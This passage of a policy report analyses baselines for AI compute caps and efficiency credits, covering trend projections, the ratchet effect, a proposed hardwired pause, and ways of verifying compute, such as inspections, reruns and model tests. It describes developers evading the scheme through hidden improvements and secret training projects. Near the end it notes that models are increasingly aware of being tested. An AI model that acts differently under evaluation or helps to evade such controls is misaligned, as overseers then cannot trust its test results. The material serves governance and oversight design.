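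x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Under the scheme, a company can sell its unused allowances at a price b per FLOP. Each operation now costs a in running costs and also uses up an allowance worth b, so the company uses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, use falls from 10 to 7.07 (in arbitrary units). A company with a fixed allocation of 10 sells the unused 2.93 and ends up better off than without the scheme.

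The algebra is correct for a fixed F, but under the allocation rule F depends on O, the company's own FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi don't analyse that case, so the calculation from here on extends their model.

Suppose the allocation responds at once to the company's use. Then F = tx, where t = B × C/E. A company exactly at the benchmark has t = 1, and one whose chips use a third less energy per FLOP has t = 1.5. Each operation still uses up one allowance, but it also earns t new ones. The cost of an operation is now a + b(1 − t), and the company uses

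x = (k/(a + b(1 − t)))^(1/(k+1)).

At t = 1, the cost of the allowance and the reward for computing cancel out, and use returns to 10. At t = 1.5, use rises to 14.1, so the company with better chips computes more than it would without the scheme. At t = 2, operations are free for the company. Above t = 2, it profits from running useless operations, as the Russian chemical plants profited from making extra waste gas.

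Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of measuring output as a two-year rolling average, which softens the effect. If the allocation depends on average use in the previous two years, an extra operation uses up an allowance now but earns new ones only later. A company that discounts future income by 10% a year values the new allowances at about 87% of their face value, and one that discounts it by 30% values them at 68%. If prices and the benchmark stay constant, replacing t with 0.87t or 0.68t gives the last two columns.

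| Company's position | Allocation follows current use | Two-year average, 10% discount | Two-year average, 30% discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the benchmark (t = 0.5) | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| At the benchmark (t = 1) | 10 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Better than the benchmark (t = 1.5) | 14.1 | 12.0 | 10.1 |

None of these reaches the 7.07 in the proof. The EU also keeps an allocation fixed until average output has changed by at least 15%, but a fast-growing AI company would pass that threshold almost every year.

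The calculation assumes a fixed price b, as the original proof does. In a whole market, a rule that issued more allowances than companies needed would push the price towards zero, and every company's use would gradually return to 10.

This also means that the proposed "cap" doesn't limit the total number of allowances, which grows with computing. The EU prevents this with a correction factor. When the benchmarks would give industry more free allowances than the law permits, the EU cuts all allocations by the same proportion, except those for the most efficient plants. In 2020 companies received about 78% of their preliminary allocations. An AI scheme could fix the total in the same way, though companies would still compete for a larger share by computing more.

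Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies improve, and the number of FLOP to fall with it. But a lower benchmark doesn't necessarily reduce the number of FLOP, because if B and E both halve, t and the number of FLOP stay the same. Their proof holds if the regulator bases allowances on a company's historical use and never updates them. They discuss that approach, called grandfathering, but cite evidence that it is worse at encouraging investment in efficient technology.

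### Why fewer operations earn nothing

Choosing FLOP as the output also determines which improvements earn credits. For example, the company might start exactly at the benchmark with the earlier chatbot query, which needs 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and 0.3 watt-hours.

| Change | FLOP per answer | Electricity used (Wh) | Allowance (Wh) | Surplus to sell (Wh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
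| Chips twice as efficient | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Half as many operations | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The company that makes both improvements uses the least electricity, but has half as much to sell as the company that only bought better chips. Halving the operations still cuts its electricity bill, but the scheme adds no reward for doing so. This is awkward for a proposal that uses DeepSeek as its example of efficiency, because DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design reduces the number of operations.

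FLOP are a doubtful unit for hardware too. Chips use less energy for 8-bit arithmetic than for 16-bit, so a company could beat the benchmark by switching to less precise operations, unless the regulator counts each precision separately. FLOP counts also leave out the gains in memory and chip connections that Epoch AI includes in its estimates.

### Counting finished tasks

The fix is to define output as something customers want and set the benchmark at the electricity that peers use to produce it. If the company in the table received 0.3 watt-hours of allowances per answer, halving the operations would leave it 0.15 to sell, as would buying better chips. Doing both would leave it 0.225.

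California's rules make a similar distinction. Where CARB can define a product, it updates a factory's allocation every year as production changes, because it wants to encourage production in the state. Where it can't, it bases the allocation on the energy the factory consumes and keeps it at a historical level. Computing operations are more like energy, which is an input, than like a product such as tomato paste. Bornstein and Bedi's rule combines this kind of input with yearly updating, which California avoids.

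Answers and tokens are the easiest units to count, but a company could inflate the count by splitting one answer into three or writing longer ones. Counting answers would also treat a one-line reply the same as a day's work by a coding agent. A better unit would be a task completed to a stated standard, such as a software fault that stays fixed, with separate benchmarks for a few dozen common kinds of work. The scheme would still encourage companies to do more tasks, so it would need the EU's correction factor to hold down total electricity use.

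Defining such a unit would be expensive. For food and drink, California hired an engineering consultancy and university researchers, who visited eight plants and interviewed managers. Many factories had no meters on individual production lines, so the researchers had to estimate how much of a boiler's steam went to each product. The work produced a list of 32 food products, from butter to pretzels. For mixtures, CARB proposed to benchmark the ingredients rather than every recipe. The same approach might work for an agent that searches, writes and tests code in one session.

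An AI regulator would have to do the same work for products that change every few months. It would need to sample real customers' tasks, which raises privacy problems, and pay people or use trusted models to judge the results. It would also need to replace the test tasks regularly, because developers would train on them. None of this looks impossible for a narrow service such as transcription. For general-purpose models, the cost of agreeing what counts as one task could easily exceed the value of the electricity saved. A plain charge on electricity would reward both kinds of efficiency without requiring anyone to define a task.

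### Thresholds tied to the largest model

Regulators can also compare developers by the size of their training runs, using what Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call a frontier-connected threshold. In their example, the regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained during that period with at least a tenth as much compute faces extra duties. This threshold rises with the frontier, whereas a fixed one such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP catches more models each year.

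| Threshold | Period | Median forecast | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | All models by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | All models by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | New models each year, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 | about 6 to 35 |

The first two rows are running totals, which exaggerates the contrast. For 2028 alone, the medians imply roughly 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 34 above 10²⁶, compared with 15 near the frontier.

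Kumar and Manning projected the total compute for AI, assigned 30% to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Their projection of a stable number of models near the frontier largely follows from that last assumption. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lets the number vary. The past median was 3 such models a year, and its scenarios for 2030 have 3, 11 and 56. So a threshold tied to the frontier might not give a regulator a predictable workload.

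The forecasts for fixed thresholds are closer to each other. Kumar and Manning expected 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, and Epoch expected about 30. Both forecasts may prove too high if other developers resemble Anthropic, which used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models.

Setting the threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. Epoch AI estimates undisclosed figures from test scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest run on its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. That figure is fairly reliable, and 6 listed models are within tenfold of it, counting only models with a numerical estimate. If the figure were too low by a factor of 2.2, the count would be 2, and if it were too high by the same factor, the count would be 16. A legal duty to report training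 compute would remove most of this uncertainty.

A baseline set by other developers' performance would not stop developers from staying just below the threshold. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to reach frontier capabilities with less training compute, including reusing parts of existing models and using more compute for inference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a 12-month threshold to define the frontier, but acknowledges that time-based thresholds also have problems.

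As with the EU's threshold, raising this one suits only a regulator that wants to monitor the leading developers. If one company trains a model ten times larger than any before, the threshold rises tenfold. A new model may then avoid extra duties it would have faced a month earlier, even though it is just as dangerous.

The compute used in the largest training run would be a poor baseline for credit because it doesn't distinguish efficiency gains from lower capability. If the largest run takes 10²⁷ FLOP and another developer uses 10²⁶, the second developer appears to have saved 90%, but it may have either found a better method or simply trained a weaker model.

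## Trend-based projections

A peer benchmark needs fresh figures from a developer's rivals, who may refuse to give them. A regulator without those figures can estimate how fast the field has been improving and assume that it will carry on at the same rate. If a task needed B(0) units of compute in year 0 and the field becomes g times as efficient each year, the baseline after t years is

B(t) = B(0)/gᵗ.

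In the running example, B(0) is 100 and the field improves threefold each year. A regulator that knows this sets the baseline at 11.1 units in year 2, so the developer that needs 10 units earns 1.1 units of credit. This removes the windfall from a fixed base year, and developers can still calculate their baselines years ahead. But the regulator has to choose g before the progress happens.

### How an error in the rate grows

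The table follows a developer that always needs 10% less compute than a typical developer. The true rate is 3, but the regulator assumes 2.5 or 4.

| Year | Typical developer needs | This developer needs | Correct credit | Baseline at g = 2.5 | Credit at g = 2.5 | Baseline at g = 4 | Credit at g = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.3 | 30 | 3.3 | 40 | 10 | 25 | None |
| 2 | 11.1 | 10 | 1.1 | 16 | 6 | 6.25 | None |
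| 3 | 3.70 | 3.33 | 0.37 | 6.40 | 3.07 | 1.56 | None |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 0.12 | 2.56 | 1.45 | 0.39 | None |

If the assumed rate is g and the true rate is r, the baseline is wrong by a factor of (r/g)ᵗ after t years. With an assumed rate of 2.5 and a true rate of 3, the baseline is 1.44 times too high in year 2 and 2.07 times too high in year 4. The credit is further off because it is the difference between the baseline and what the developer uses, which is small when the baseline is correct. If the developer uses 10% less than the correct baseline, the credit is 5.4 times too large in year 2 and 11.7 times too large in year 4.

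The credit per task shrinks over time, but the developer can do more tasks. If it keeps using 100 units of compute a year, it does 10 tasks in year 2 and 90 in year 4, and should earn 11.1 units of credit in each of those years. With a rate of 2.5, it earns 60 units in year 2 and 130 in year 4, when the credit exceeds the 100 units it uses.

With an assumed rate of 4, the developer earns no credit, even though it is ahead of the field every year. To earn credit in year 4, it would have to use less than a third as much compute as a typical developer.

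The regulator has very little room for error in choosing the rate. To keep the year-2 credit between zero and twice the correct amount, it has to pick a rate between 2.86 and 3.16. For year 4, the range narrows to between 2.93 and 3.08. The error is proportionally smaller for developers that are far ahead. A developer that needs half as much compute as a typical one should earn 5.6 units in year 2, and would earn 10.4 if the regulator picked a rate of 2.5.

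If the limit is on spending, the regulator has to estimate how fast chips improve as well as how fast algorithms do. *From AGI to ASI* puts the growth in compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. Multiplied by a threefold annual gain from algorithms, this gives a combined gain of about 4.5 times a year. If the regulator underestimates both rates by 10%, the baseline is 52% too high by year 2.

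### Choosing the period and the models

Researchers estimate g by plotting the compute that models from different dates needed to reach the same performance. On a logarithmic scale, steady progress appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the rate. Published rates for training are mostly between about 2 and 6 times a year, which would put the year-2 baseline between 25 and 2.8 units.

Some of this spread comes from the choice of period. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a break in the growth of leading models' capability in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 points a year on their scale before that date and 0.689 afterwards. A rough calculation converts these figures into efficiency rates. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest models, it accounts for about 0.27 points a year. The remainder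 is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 1.6 times a year before the break and 12 times a year after it. A regulator would set the year-2 baseline at 38 units using the earlier period and at 0.7 using the later one.

The later rate is probably too high for a limit on training. Reasoning models spread in those months, and part of their capability comes from using more compute when they answer. The acceleration also fell just short of the twofold change that Ho, Denain and colleagues had set as their detection threshold. But a developer applying for credit would have its own reason to argue for the earlier period, since a lower rate gives it a higher baseline.

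The estimate also depends on which models are used. The same researchers get their central estimate of a factor of 6 a year from the most capable models at each date. When they use the models with the best algorithms instead, they get a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Estimates for image classification are also uncertain. Tadepalli cites one in which the compute needed halves every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That interval allows a year-2 baseline of between 1.6 and 51 units.

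### Fishing boats and Australian factories

Trend projections work better where progress is slow. Some fisheries regulators limit the days that boats may spend at sea, but a boat catches more per day as its owner fits better engines, nets and sonar. Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed estimates of this increase in *On the creeping increase of vessels' fishing power* (2019) and put it at about 2% to 4% a year for most fisheries. At 3% a year, 100 days of fishing after a decade are equivalent to 134 days at the start, so the regulator must cut the limit to 74 days to keep fishing pressure constant. AI methods that improve threefold a year produce the same 34% gain in about three months.

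An error in the rate is also less serious in a fishery than in AI. If the regulator assumes gains of 2% a year when the truth is 4%, it allows 82 days after ten years when it should allow 68, an excess of 21%. In AI, assuming a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 3 produces an error of that size within about a year. Even so, Palomares and Pauly found that studies of short periods tended to report faster gains. Researchers often study a fishery just after a new technology arrives.

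Australia's Safeguard Mechanism is a baseline-and-credit scheme for industrial facilities that emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Facilities that exceed their baselines can buy credits or offsets. Baselines fall by 4.9% a year until 2029–30, according to Carbon Market Institute's *safeguard mechanism performance promising as industry prepares for critical review* (2026). The decline is linear, so a baseline of 100 falls to 65.7 over seven years.

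The government derived that rate from its climate targets, not from a forecast of what facilities would do anyway. Net emissions from all covered facilities should not exceed 100 million tonnes in 2029–30, or 1,233 million tonnes over the decade, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *2024–25 Safeguard Mechanism data insights*. Deriving the rate from targets avoids having to estimate g. But the baseline then shows only whether a facility is doing its share towards the target, not whether its reductions are additional, so the facility can earn credits for a reduction it would have made regardless.

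A falling baseline limits how long one improvement can earn credit. RepuTex's *Sensitivities for Safeguard Mechanism emissions* (2026) explains that a project that cuts a facility's emissions earns credits until the baseline drops below the new level. If a factory with constant output cuts its emissions by 20% as the scheme begins, and its baseline starts at its old emissions, it would earn credits for about four years. If the developer in the running example reaches 10 units at the start of year 2 and then stops improving, a continuously falling baseline reaches that level in about five weeks.

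RenewEconomy reports that the scheme's total covered emissions fell by 2.3% in 2024–25, to 132.8 million tonnes, while 141 of the 208 facilities exceeded their baselines. Critics quoted in its article *Australia's flagship climate policy “failing miserably” to cut actual emissions, says report* calculate that the fall is less than 0.4% when facilities that joined or left the scheme are excluded. Similarly, if a large developer closed, an AI regulator could mistake its unused compute for an efficiency gain.

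### Why AI progress may leave the trend

Even a rate that is correct on average causes over-crediting if progress arrives in jumps. Suppose one discovery makes the field nine times as efficient over two years, and it is equally likely to come at the start of either year. The regulator correctly assumes an average threefold gain per year and sets the year-1 baseline at 33.3.

If the discovery comes early, a typical developer needs 11.1 units in year 1 and the developer in the example needs 10, so it deserves 1.1 units of credit but receives 23.3. If the discovery comes late, the developer needs 90 units and deserves 10 units of credit but receives none. Its average credit is 11.7 units, about twice the 5.6 it deserves. The errors don't cancel because the regulator issues credits when the baseline is too high but takes nothing back when it is too low.

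AI progress seems to come in jumps. On a logarithmic scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers alone accounts for 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

AI systems may also speed up the research. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI could design, train and improve its own successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). If AI assistance raised the field's gain from threefold in year 1 to fivefold in year 2, a typical developer would need 6.7 units by year 2, and the example developer would need 6. A baseline projected at the old rate would still be 11.1, so the example developer would earn 5.1 units of credit instead of the 0.7 it deserved. OpenAI's unusually fast progress in pre-training during 2026 suggests that regulators shouldn't dismiss this possibility.

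A limit on compute could instead slow efficiency gains, since much of the past progress may have depended on growing training runs. If a cap stopped that growth, and the only remaining improvements were those that work at any scale, efficiency would rise by a factor of about 1.1 a year, and a typical developer would still need 83 units in year 2. No one would then earn credit against a baseline of 11.1, though this is an extreme case.

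To slow AI progress, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies spend at most 15% of their compute on capabilities research. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. If they are right, a rate of progress estimated from 2025 and 2026 would be too high for the years under the cap.

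A successful crediting scheme raises the rate of efficiency improvement. Suppose the field would improve threefold a year without credits but improves 3.3-fold with them. A typical developer then needs 9.2 units in year 2 instead of 11.1, and the saving of 1.9 units is additional. If the regulator re-estimates the trend from these results, it gets 3.3 and sets the baseline at 9.2. That baseline includes the scheme's whole effect, so the typical developer earns no credit for it. To avoid this, the regulator would have to estimate the trend from developers outside the scheme, but they would be copying the methods of those inside it.

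### Correcting the rate

A regulator that has assumed 2.5 can limit the damage in several ways. The table shows the effect of each in year 2, when the correct credit is 1.1.

| Remedy | Baseline | Credit | What the developer knows when it invests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 | 6 | Its baseline for every year |
| Restart from the field's actual level each year | 13.3 | 3.3 | Its baseline for the coming year |
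| Replace the assumed rate with last year's actual rate | 13.3 | 3.3 | The formula, but not the next rate |
| Choose a cautious rate of 6.3 from the outset | 2.5 | None | Its baseline, and that it will probably earn nothing |
| Recalculate the baseline after the year ends | 11.1 | 1.1 | At most, an upper limit on its baseline |

Short crediting periods stop the error from compounding. If the regulator restarts the projection every six months, the credit falls to 2.2, about twice what it should be. But each restart requires up-to-date figures on what other developers need, so the regulator has to collect the same data as for a peer benchmark.

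Automatically updating the rate works well if progress is steady. Combined with a yearly restart, it would bring the year-2 baseline to exactly 11.1. When the pace of progress changes, the update comes late or responds to noise. In simulations, Ho, Denain and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months, but when no acceleration had happened, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. A regulator could use such a signal to start a review, but shouldn't let it change the baseline by itself.

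A cautious rate, such as the 6.3 in the table, protects the limit. That figure is the top of the 95% interval in the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It gives developers a predictable baseline, but only a developer more than four times as efficient as the typical one would earn any credit in year 2. In a field with narrower uncertainty, a cautious rate would require a much smaller lead over the typical developer.

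Recalculating the baseline after the fact gives the most accurate credit, but it leaves developers least certain of how much credit they will receive. The regulator also has to wait for the recalculation before issuing credits, since it can't recover compute that a developer has already used.

The Paris Agreement's carbon crediting scheme, the Article 6.4 mechanism, uses versions of all these remedies. UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, a standard adopted in 2025, requires developers to reduce any baseline that comes from past emissions at the start of the project. They either use the bottom of the 95% uncertainty interval or subtract 10% of the gap between the baseline and the project's expected emissions, whichever gives the lower baseline.

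Suppose past emissions were 100 tonnes, the project expects to emit 80, and the uncertainty is 5%. The first calculation gives 95 tonnes and the second gives 98, so the baseline is 95. Scoop's *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market*, which carries the UN's announcement, describes the cut as, for example, 10% below business as usual, but here the 10% rule alone would lower the 100 tonnes by only 2.

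After the first year, the baseline must fall by at least 1% of its first-year level annually, in steps no more than three years apart. Every year, the project must also compare its baseline with a cautious estimate of what would have happened without the project, updated with that year's data, and use the lower of the two. It must redo the whole baseline scenario when the crediting period is renewed. The yearly check can only lower the baseline, so investors know in advance the most they can earn.

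The minimum cuts would be far too small for AI. If the developer in the running example started in year 1 with a baseline of 100 and expected to use 30 units, the 10% rule would lower the baseline to 93, and the 1% rule would take it to about 92 in year 2. The standard also requires methods to account for technological trends, and most of the reduction would have to come from that requirement. For new plants, one option is to average the performance of capacity built in the past three years. In AI, if equal capacity were built each year, the average for years −1 to 1 would be 144 units, while a typical developer would need 11.1 in year 2.

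Uncertainty about the baseline also discourages additional savings before any others. In the earlier example, $5 million of credits made research programmes costing between $20 million and $25 million worthwhile. If the developer sees an even chance that a revised baseline will cancel its credits, the credits are worth only $2.5 million to it, and programmes costing more than $22.5 million no longer go ahead. Programmes costing less than $20 million go ahead regardless, and still collect credits whenever the baseline turns out to be generous.

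Trends are probably most useful over short gaps, to bring slightly old peer data up to date. In the previous chapter, a three-month-old peer average gave the developer 5.8 units of credit instead of 2. If the regulator had projected that average forward by three months, even at the wrong rate of 2.5, the credit would have been 2.6 units.

### The ratchet effect

Updating the baseline gives developers a reason to perform below their ability, because a good result this year can lead to a stricter baseline next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980), using the case of a manager who earns a bonus for beating a target that moves with past performance.

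Suppose the bonus is b for each unit above the target, the next target rises by a fraction λ of the excess, and the manager discounts future income at a yearly rate i. An extra unit of output earns b now but makes later bonuses smaller. Adding up those losses leaves the manager with

b × i/(i + λ).

If credits are worth $250,000 per unit, the discount rate is 10% and the baseline absorbs half of each year's improvement, beating the baseline by one more unit is worth only about $42,000. If the baseline absorbs the whole improvement, that value falls to about $23,000. These figures apply to savings that take new effort every year.

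AI developers would still have little reason to delay a real improvement. At the earlier prices, postponing a saving of one unit costs $1 million in compute and forfeits this year's credit, while the easier future baseline is worth less than $250,000. Developers would have more reason to hide the improvement, by using their best method for their own work and a worse one for the runs that determine the baseline.

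The regulator can weaken this incentive by updating the baseline from the whole field's results. With five equally weighted developers, one developer's improvement moves the average by a fifth of that improvement. If the baseline again moves by half of the average improvement each year, an extra unit is worth about $208,000 to the developer that makes it. If the regulator leaves each developer's own results out of that developer's baseline, the ratchet disappears, unless the developers agree to hold back improvements.

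### How long a hardwired pause would last

Some proposals without efficiency credits also depend on a forecast of g. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which two of them explain in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Governments would register and monitor the training chips already in use and gradually retire them.

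Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, estimates the pause would last "maybe 10 years", assuming the United States and China both take part. In Mint, three of the researchers write that it could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They acknowledge that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide.

Cheating would currently take an enormous number of chips. William Fithian, another of the researchers, says that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over perhaps four to six months. The table shows how efficiency gains would reduce the number needed to train an equally capable model in the same time. It uses 1,000 chips as an illustrative threshold below which inspectors might miss a secret project.

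| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips needed after 10 years | Years until 1,000 chips are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times | 39,000 | 48 |
| 1.5 times | 1,700 | 11 |
| 2 times | 100 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 2 | 4.2 |

On these assumptions, a ten-year pause requires efficiency to improve by a factor of no more than about 1.6 a year, well below most recent estimates. The pause itself might slow progress to that rate, because researchers would have fewer and fewer chips for testing new training methods. Gundlach and colleagues also expect limits on compute to make large improvements harder to discover. But existing models would keep running and could help with the research.

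Retiring the training chips could also leave less compute for a secret project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a different scenario, in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while compute keeps growing. Even if both comply, a secret project could reach the frozen frontier in less time with each passing year. If the compute available to such a project doubled and its methods became three times as efficient each year, its effective compute would grow sixfold annually. A project that started with a hundredth of the effective compute it needed would then have enough in about two and a half years.

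## What can be verified and what cannot

Every baseline needs measurements, and a developer hoping for credit will supply most of them itself. In the running example, its application makes four statements:

1. The developer used 10 units of compute.
2. Its model reached the agreed level of performance.
3. The baseline method would have needed 100 units to reach the same level.
4. Without the credit, the developer would have used 12 units.

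Chip logs, bills and power meters help to check the first statement, and a test of the finished model helps to check the second. An evaluator can investigate the third by training models with the old method, at least on a smaller scale. The fourth describes a hypothetical year, so nobody can observe it, however good the monitoring, but dated plans, the behaviour of similar developers and the likely profit all help to estimate it.

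The four kinds of baseline need different parts of this evidence.

| Baseline | Compute used | Performance reached | What the baseline method needed | What would have happened without the credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed base year | This developer's | This developer's | From old records or a rerun | Not needed to calculate the credit |
| Counterfactual scenario | This developer's | This developer's | For the methods it would have had | Needed |
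| Peer benchmark | Every developer's | Every developer's | Not needed | Not needed to calculate the credit |
| Trend projection | This developer's | This developer's | For the starting year, plus an estimated rate | Not needed to calculate the credit |

A regulator can calculate three of the four credits without knowing what would have happened otherwise, but it can't then claim that the savings are additional.

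Some baselines also require more accurate measurements than others. Suppose the regulator can measure compute to within 5%, so a measurement of 10 units could mean 9.5 to 10.5. Against a fixed baseline of 100, the credit is between 89.5 and 90.5, so the error hardly matters. Against a peer benchmark of 11.1, the credit is between 0.6 and 1.6.

### Counting the computing

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for calculating a cloud customer's use:

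Compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the developer achieves 40% of that speed in practice (its utilisation), the total is about 10²⁵ FLOP. An auditor can get the number of chips and hours from the bill and the peak speed from the chip's specifications, but utilisation is harder to verify. If the auditor knows only that it was between 35% and 45%, the total could be off by an eighth in either direction, which is more than the 10% lead that earns the developer its credit against a peer benchmark.

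Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms by how ready they are. Cloud providers' records are usable now, and cheap, because providers already track chip-hours and power draw for billing. The records show when a developer trains and at what scale, but not how it trains. Their main weakness is that each provider has records only for its own customers, and there are no billing records for chips a developer owns. Ansari also notes that EU, US and UK policy has relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check.

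A tamper-resistant counter inside the chip could measure utilisation directly. H100s already have performance counters, but these are for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest operator. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. One design would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, so the delay is probably a bigger obstacle than the space needed on the chip.

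Sensors outside the chip can at least show what kind of work it is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a classifier that uses electrical current to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for model families it wasn't trained on. Suppose 50 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the classifier correctly classifies 97% of each kind. It would flag about 49 training runs and 29 other jobs, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. The classifier could help an inspector decide which jobs to examine, but it doesn't count the operations a chip performs.

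Gaps in the records do more damage in a crediting scheme than under a plain cap. If 5 units of use go unrecorded under a plain cap, the developer can exceed the cap by 5 units. In a crediting scheme, the same 5 units also look like a saving and earn 5 credits, so the developer can exceed the cap by 10 units.

### Inspectors on site

MIRI's draft treaty, as set out by Scher and colleagues, has unusually detailed inspection terms. Each country would register every cluster larger than 16 H100s within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' locations, types, numbers and connections, with serial numbers where available. Countries would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The treaty's technical body could monitor data centres with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could also have operators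 declare what their chips were doing and then rerun some of that work to check. If it still couldn't get enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP began, the technical body would receive all the training code and data, and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. They could examine the data under supervision but couldn't remove data or storage devices. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training. A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the United States and China both agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

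The treaty also counts operations either as performed or converted to their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher figure, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

In a crediting scheme, these terms would provide good evidence of how much compute a developer used and which methods it used. Dated code could also show when it adopted each method, but none of this evidence would show whether it did so because of the credit.

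In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think countries could start physical inspections of data centres immediately, while most of the other approaches they review need years of research. The main cost would be staff, but American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers than nuclear plants.

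Developers would have to reveal their training code and data, which are among their most valuable assets, and MIRI's technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Countries might accept this to prevent a catastrophe, but a company is unlikely to accept it for a few units of credit. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests having an AI system read the code and report only what is relevant to compliance. The inspectors would then need to know that the system had read the right code and worked properly. Developers could reveal less by keeping records and showing selected ones on request, but Scher considers this weaker evidence.

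### Testing the finished model

Testing a model on held-out data takes little compute compared with training it. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters uses about 10¹² FLOP per token. Running it on a billion tokens of test data would therefore take about 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

Microsoft showed that the technique is mature by scoring its own model on OpenAI's data. An agreed test would also need data that no developer had trained on and that an independent body kept secret. OpenAI's main test data is its own internal code, which it may not want to give to a regulator. The scores are sensitive too, because publishing them shows competitors more clearly where a developer stands. OpenAI acknowledges this but decided that shared safety measures mattered more.

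Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties in evaluating another party's model. The evaluator has to know it is testing the right model, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the test has to measure what it is supposed to. Secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved could help with the first two, though current AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

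The third difficulty is worse for capability budgets than for efficiency credits. A developer applying for a credit wants a high score and so has reason to show what its model can do, while a developer under a capability budget would prefer a low one. Scher notes that evaluators can't currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models are increasingly aware of being tested. A surprising score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't conclusive.

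### Repeating part of the work

An evaluator can repeat part of a training run to check that it happened as the developer reported. *OVIG* (2026) describes systems that save intermediate versions of a model during training, so that a verifier can replay selected steps and compare the results. The verifier has to allow for small numerical differences, which arise even when the developer's report is accurate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes running the replay inside secure hardware, so that a customer can check work on a proprietary model.

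Checking a random sample of a run takes much less compute than repeating all of it. Suppose a log divides a run into 10,000 equal segments and 5% of them are false. An evaluator who repeats 59 randomly chosen segments, about 0.6% of the run, has a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. But these methods are still at the research stage for large training runs. Rival countries would also need a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order."

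Reruns can also compare the old training method with the new one, which is the best evidence for what the baseline method would have needed. Developers already do this for their own research, but without an independent evaluator. Suppose an evaluator trains one model with each method at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, then extrapolates to 10²⁵, since gains can depend on scale. The six runs take 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If 10²⁵ FLOP is 100 units, that is 2.2 units, or $2.2 million at the earlier price of $1 million a unit. Under the counterfactual baseline, the developer earned only 2 credits per task, together worth $500,000, so it would have to do the task five times to cover the cost of the test. It would also have to show the evaluator both training methods.

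### Signed records and mathematical proofs

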